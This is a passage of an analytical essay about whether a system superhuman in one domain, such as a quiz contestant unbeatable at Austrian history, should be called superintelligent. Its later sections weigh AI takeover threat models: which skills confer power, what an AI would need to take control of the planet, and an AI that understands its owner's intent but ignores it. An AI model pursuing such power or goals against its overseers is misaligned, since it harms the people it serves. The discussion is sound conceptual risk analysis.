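Among the four language models, the correlation between chess and history is 1, but adding the chess program lowers it to −0.09. Leaderboards for language models leave out chess programs because they can't read the questions, so the high correlations on those leaderboards hold only for language models. These models learn from overlapping text, most have similar designs, and their developers try to improve them on the same benchmarks. These reasons for being good at several things don't apply to a system built for one job.

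In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences among people but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI". He compares it to an overall rating for cars. A car with a more powerful engine often has a better suspension and sound system too, but this does not explain how engines work. He adds that recalling strings of digits is part of many IQ tests, and that since the 1970s a few lines of code have been able to do it far better than any person. This ability does not help a computer drive a car or find a cure for cancer.

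Pinker is right about systems built for one job. A dragster has an enormous engine and no sound system because its builders cared only about speed. But "completely irrelevant" is too strong for language models, whose abilities also share a common factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more accurate in saying that IQ-style puzzles correlate with some broader capacity, at best, "in one species". A correlation measured in one population supports predictions about other members of that population, but it may not hold outside it.

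### What the contestant's score tells us

The quiz contestant is human, so the correlations between human abilities apply. We expect a brilliant historian to be good at other things because brilliant historians usually are. But the thought experiment stipulates that this contestant is ordinary in every other category, so their excellence in history isn't evidence of general ability.

The ten tests from Clara's example show how much difference this makes. When all the tests have the same correlation *r* with one another, the best prediction for a new test from *k* known scores is

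*r* × (sum of the scores) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

with each score measured in standard deviations from the mean. If we know only that the contestant scores 3.1 in history, the prediction is 0.5 × 3.1, or about 1.5, as it was for Clara. If we also know that the contestant scores exactly 0 on the nine other tests, it is 0.5 × 3.1 / 5.5, or about 0.28. On an eleventh test, we should therefore expect the contestant to do better than about 61% of people, instead of 94%. A higher history score would raise this a little, but the ordinary scores would still count for more than the perfect one.

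Whether a machine's excellence in one domain predicts ability in others depends on the kind of machine. If a new general-purpose language model scored highest in Austrian history, it would be reasonable to expect good scores in other subjects, because such models usually do well across subjects if they do well in one. If a company built a system only to answer questions about Austria, there would be no group of similar systems in which to look for a correlation, so the only way to find out whether it could do arithmetic would be to test it.

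## Should a one-domain expert be called superintelligent?

Suppose everyone accepts test results showing that the contestant is unbeatable at Austrian history and ordinary at everything else. They could still disagree about whether to call the contestant "superintelligent". Some would not use the word, others would use it only if they could add "at Austrian history", and a third group thinks the whole set of terms is a mistake.

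### No, because the word implies breadth

If being better than every human at one thing were enough, many things would be superintelligent, including bats and calculators. So would two animals that the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) mentions in *Superintelligence is already here, today*: chimpanzees, which have better working memory than people, and Smith's pet rabbit, which is much better at telling sounds apart. Sotos objects even to the phrase "narrow superintelligence" as wordy and a corruption of the standard definition.

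Another reason Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold is that they expect the first AI with human-level general intelligence to be superhuman at many tasks already, so superhuman skill at a few tasks can't distinguish a superintelligence from such a system. They even say that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. It would have a breadth of expertise that no person has. On their view, great breadth can partly make up for a lack of superhuman skill, but a system that is superhuman in only one domain is too narrow to be a superintelligence.

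The calculator is a slightly unfair example, though. It may seem a silly candidate because it is narrow, or because multiplying by a fixed procedure takes no intelligence. We can separate these explanations by imagining a machine that can only do knot theory, the mathematics of tangled loops, but solves one famous problem after another and invents new methods as it goes. This machine is about as narrow as a calculator, yet calling it "superintelligent at knot theory" sounds reasonable.

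Defenders of the breadth requirement can reply that only the whole phrase, including "at knot theory", sounds reasonable. They can also point out that people keep changing their minds about which skills take intelligence. Smith writes that a hundred years ago the popular idea of intelligence would probably have included fast calculation and memorization, but people stopped counting these once computers could do them. The same happened with chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark attributed to John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." If a machine ever solved every problem in knot theory, people might decide that knot theory had never needed much intelligence either. Anyone who requires breadth can avoid deciding, skill by skill, which ones take intelligence.

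### Yes, within its domain

Other writers use "superintelligence" for narrow systems, but say which domain they mean. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, point out that Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences alongside superintelligence in the strict sense. They give Deep Blue and AlphaZero as examples, and call Deep Blue the narrower of the two. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses the same phrase for systems with superhuman depth in a bounded domain, and proposes building coordinated "societies" of them instead of one huge generalist.

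Ordinary English also works this way. A strong swimmer may not be strong at tennis, and a tall six-year-old is not a tall person. Likewise, calling something "superintelligent at Austrian history" doesn't imply anything about its skill at arithmetic.

The phrase also gives people a name for machines they may need to discuss. Erler and Müller consider an AI adviser on moral questions that would be better informed than any human expert and better at processing information, but would not need general intelligence. They add that engineers who could build such an adviser could probably also build advisers on money, health and happiness, which may not require more complex reasoning. They argue that domain-specific superintelligences alone could cause serious disruption and threaten many occupations, including, to some extent, that of professional ethicist.

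Susan Schneider's word "hyperintelligence", which covers both savant systems and superintelligences, is a possible compromise. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Schneider wants to correct the assumption that AI must become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. The chatbots she discusses already surpassed people in some ways, and developers would have had to "dumb down" these skills to make them indistinguishable from a normal person. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning may not get one.

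Smith calls today's AI superintelligent without qualification, even though its abilities are "jagged" and people still do some things better. He argues that AI now combines roughly human-level language and reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, so it can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every complex subject at once, which no person can do.

That argument is weaker support for calling the quiz contestant superintelligent than it might seem. Smith describes the computers that came before modern AI as very powerful but very narrow, and doesn't call them superintelligent. In his account, the change was that machines acquired broad, ordinary ability. The contestant has that too, but is superhuman in only one subject. The closest real case is one of Smith's examples, the mathematician Terence Tao. Smith compares discussing mathematics with Tao to talking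 to a superhuman, but expects that Tao would just sound fairly smart about where to get lunch. Few people would conclude that Tao is a superintelligence.

People easily drop "domain-specific" from "domain-specific superintelligence." A company with an unbeatable quiz machine could announce that it had built a superintelligence, and many readers would imagine a machine that could outthink them at everything. Defenders of the term can reply that careful writers should keep the qualifier, and that adding a qualifier to a noun doesn't always name a kind of that thing. Just as a toy gun is not a gun, a domain-specific superintelligence need not be a superintelligence. This is a good reply, but it concedes most of what people who insist on breadth want, because the quiz machine is then not superintelligent without qualification.

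*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* also concedes that real problems rarely stay within one domain. A decision about a single patient may involve the heart, the kidneys, drugs, scans, insurance rules and the patient's likely behavior. The proposed society of specialists is meant to supply the breadth that each specialist lacks.

Whether specialists are more powerful together than alone depends on how well they combine. In the toy model from *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a mind's power is the product of its scores on three abilities. Two minds with scores of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) each have a power of 2,500. Ideally, they would combine into (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. But if they interfere with each other and reach only (21, 21, 5), their combined power is 2,205, which is less than either has alone.

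### The categories are faulty

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather ask how "familiar" an intelligence is, meaning how much it resembles ours in its outward behavior or its inner workings. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. A "strange" intelligence can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that almost no person would make, sometimes within the same domain.

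They illustrate this with programs that label pictures. Researchers found that changes no person would notice could make such a program mislabel a picture. Critics concluded that the programs had never learned what the objects were. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. The programs' method usually gave the same answers as ours but failed on different pictures. Similarly, a machine with the contestant's scores might give answers about Austria that look like a historian's but reach them by a method no historian would recognize.

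Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an earlier version of this case in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people cannot do.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that humans are general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. For example, ordinary computers play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

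In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this kind of intelligence if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. By this standard, the contestant's perfect performance in one category matters much less than how long the contestant would need to master the next. AlphaFold is their example of successful specialization, but it would not qualify either, since it can't learn another task.

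*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also focuses on learning rather than performance, specifically on who does the adapting when circumstances change. A system that needs a hundred human interventions per use is narrower than one that needs ten. If the quiz replaces Austria with Hungary, a human contestant who learns Hungarian history at a library isn't narrow in this sense, but a machine that has to wait for engineers to retrain it is, even if it ends up giving the same answers.

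Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that the argument about human limits confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

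They are right about that, and the standard they are responding to is very generous, since an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could also do anything computable if somebody supplied the program. But people aren't as narrow as AlphaFold just because they can't learn everything. A person can learn chess, plumbing and Hungarian, at least to an ordinary level. The proposed replacement also reintroduces breadth, because it requires a system to be able to learn *any* task that humans can do.

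The argument against a single scale of intelligence also does not undermine the standard definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with people domain by domain and so needs no total score.

### Is the dispute only about words?

One way to find out is to stop using the word "superintelligent" and see what the parties still disagree about. They should all be able to accept the following answers about a human contestant.

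| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can anyone beat the contestant at Austrian history? | No |
| Can the contestant beat an average player in another category? | About half the time |
| Does the perfect category show that the contestant learns fast? | Only if we know how much preparation it took |
| Could the contestant do a doctor's job? | No more than any other untrained adult |
| Could the contestant design a more capable mind? | No more than any other untrained adult |

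Given these answers, calling the contestant superintelligent or not adds no information about what it can do. To that extent, the dispute is about how to use the word, like the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, in which both sides agree about its size and orbit.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer the objection that their argument is merely semantic by saying that semantics matter a great deal when a term names the goal of an entire field. If researchers believe humans are the model of generality, they may aim to imitate humans, which would be too limited a goal. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that one choice is true and another false.

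Some of the disagreement remains even with the ban. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a machine that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine with both superhuman strengths and lasting gaps is much more likely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds work differently from machines. Smith suspects that humans may already be close to the best possible performance in taste, judgment and intuition. These are predictions about the world, and future machines could prove any of them wrong.

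Another factual question is whether specialists will keep beating generalists at the specialists' own jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues expect them to, because resources are limited and training on one task can interfere with another. In their view, a single AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. AlphaFold fits their prediction, but in mathematics general models have overtaken the specialized systems that led in 2024. Specialization probably helps most where a job has its own kind of data, as protein folding does, and less where ideas from distant fields are useful.

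### Which domain matters more than how many

Whether the label is helpful depends on what people want it for. A hospital buying software to read X-rays cares about a single domain, while a psychologist comparing minds cares about many. Much of the public interest in superintelligence comes from concern about whether a machine could gain power over events. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of their book about AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as AI that people can't compete with in any practically important domain. But they add that this standard is plausibly "overkill", since a less capable AI could still cause human extinction.

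The number of domains in which someone is superhuman is a poor guide to their power. A contestant who added perfect scores in Hungarian history, opera and rivers would then have four superhuman domains, but hardly any more influence. Someone who was superhuman only at persuasion could get money from investors and help from experts.

Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* concludes that the most dangerous AI might have only a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area. But its formula treats the three abilities alike, so it doesn't indicate which area that would be. A small change would let the formula distinguish between domains. Suppose power is proportional to a person's score for persuasion, but only to the tenth root of their score for history. Doubling the persuasion score then doubles the person's power, while doubling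 the history score raises it by about 7%. The tenth root is invented, but it is hard to deny that ability in some domains adds more power than ability in others.

Programming looks more like persuasion than like trivia, because a program can do work in other domains. It is also close to the skill that Good thought would set off an intelligence explosion. Many people in the AI industry now expect general superintelligence to follow soon after AI can do all the research needed to build better AI. Reed (2026) disputes this in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A system that designs its own successors needs a way to tell which are better. That is fairly easy for code, which either passes its tests or doesn't, but much harder for diplomacy or running a business. A superhuman programmer might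 therefore produce ever better programmers without producing a good diplomat.

Sotos makes the most direct case for looking at domains, and separates an intelligence from the things it can control. An intelligence that cannot communicate or move anything is harmless, however brilliant it is. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. The same brain in Switzerland could not have caused those deaths. Snakes, with their tiny brains, kill about a hundred thousand people every year.

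Sotos concludes from this that savant software in biotechnology is a more urgent danger than superintelligence. Such software has to come first, because a superintelligence must be superhuman in every domain, including biotechnology. Savant software also doesn't need its own goals or common sense if a malicious person is using it. A person with this software is at least as good as an ordinary human at everything and superhuman in one or two domains. The quiz contestant has the same profile, but in Austrian history, which is a less dangerous subject.

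Sotos tries to put numbers on this. Suppose *N* people each have the ability to end civilization, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any given year. The median time until one of them does is

ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

years. With 3,000 such people and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same *P* is like adding one more person, and shortens the median by only 28 days.

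The result depends heavily on that *P*. Sotos considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, and calculates that it would pose as much risk as about 50,000 people. Added to the original 3,000, it would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that the world will probably have 50,000 such people before it has such a machine. Even then, adding the machine would halve the median, from about 14 years to 7. So superintelligence matters more than the title of Sotos's paper suggests. The argument that one dangerous domain can be enough doesn't depend on these figures.

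### Acting on the world takes many abilities

Critics can reply that hardly anything important depends on just one ability. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to divide time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. An expert in only one of these would not know how to balance it against the others.

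A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and an ordinary person has a 50% chance of completing each step. The whole plan then succeeds about 3% of the time. If the person becomes perfect at one ability, the figure rises only to about 6%. Someone with a 90% chance at every step would succeed about 59% of the time.

Breadth also gives a system more chances to succeed. Another participant observes that a general system can search for alternatives when one approach fails, while a narrow system has only one. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, a mind that can try all of them has a 65% chance that at least one will work.

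Smith's essay supports the critics here. To take control of the planet, Smith thinks, AI would still need permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of everything involved in producing AI. Skill in one subject, however great, would not supply all of these. Smith does think AI could take control without being better than people at every mental task, as humans did despite having worse short-term memory than chimpanzees.

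The reply is weaker when the expert can borrow the missing abilities. If a perfect persuader recruits helpers who each have a 90% chance of completing one of the other four steps, the plan succeeds 66% of the time, which is better than the all-rounder manages alone. Borrowing can also go the other way, as when a malicious person with ordinary abilities uses savant software for the extraordinary one. Perfect knowledge of Austrian history is less useful for either kind of borrowing, because it would persuade few people to help and few plans require it.

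Having odd goals is different from lacking abilities. In *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, Armstrong imagines telling the foreman of a paperclip factory to improve efficiency, and finding that the foreman plans to conquer the country and turn its whole economy over to paperclips. We would conclude that the foreman was an idiot and therefore no threat. We couldn't conclude the same about a superintelligent AI with that plan, because it might know exactly what its owner had meant and not care. Armstrong's AI is foolish only in its motives and has all the abilities that its plan requires, so the example gives no reason to think that a system with one superhuman skill could carry out such a plan by itself.

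The label "superintelligent" can mislead people who are judging danger, whether it includes one-domain experts or only systems that are superhuman at virtually everything. A regulator who used the broader definition would have to inspect chess programs and quiz machines, while one who used the narrower definition would overlook a program that was superhuman only at designing viruses. Either regulator would do better to ask what the system is good at, what it can control, and who can supply the abilities it lacks.
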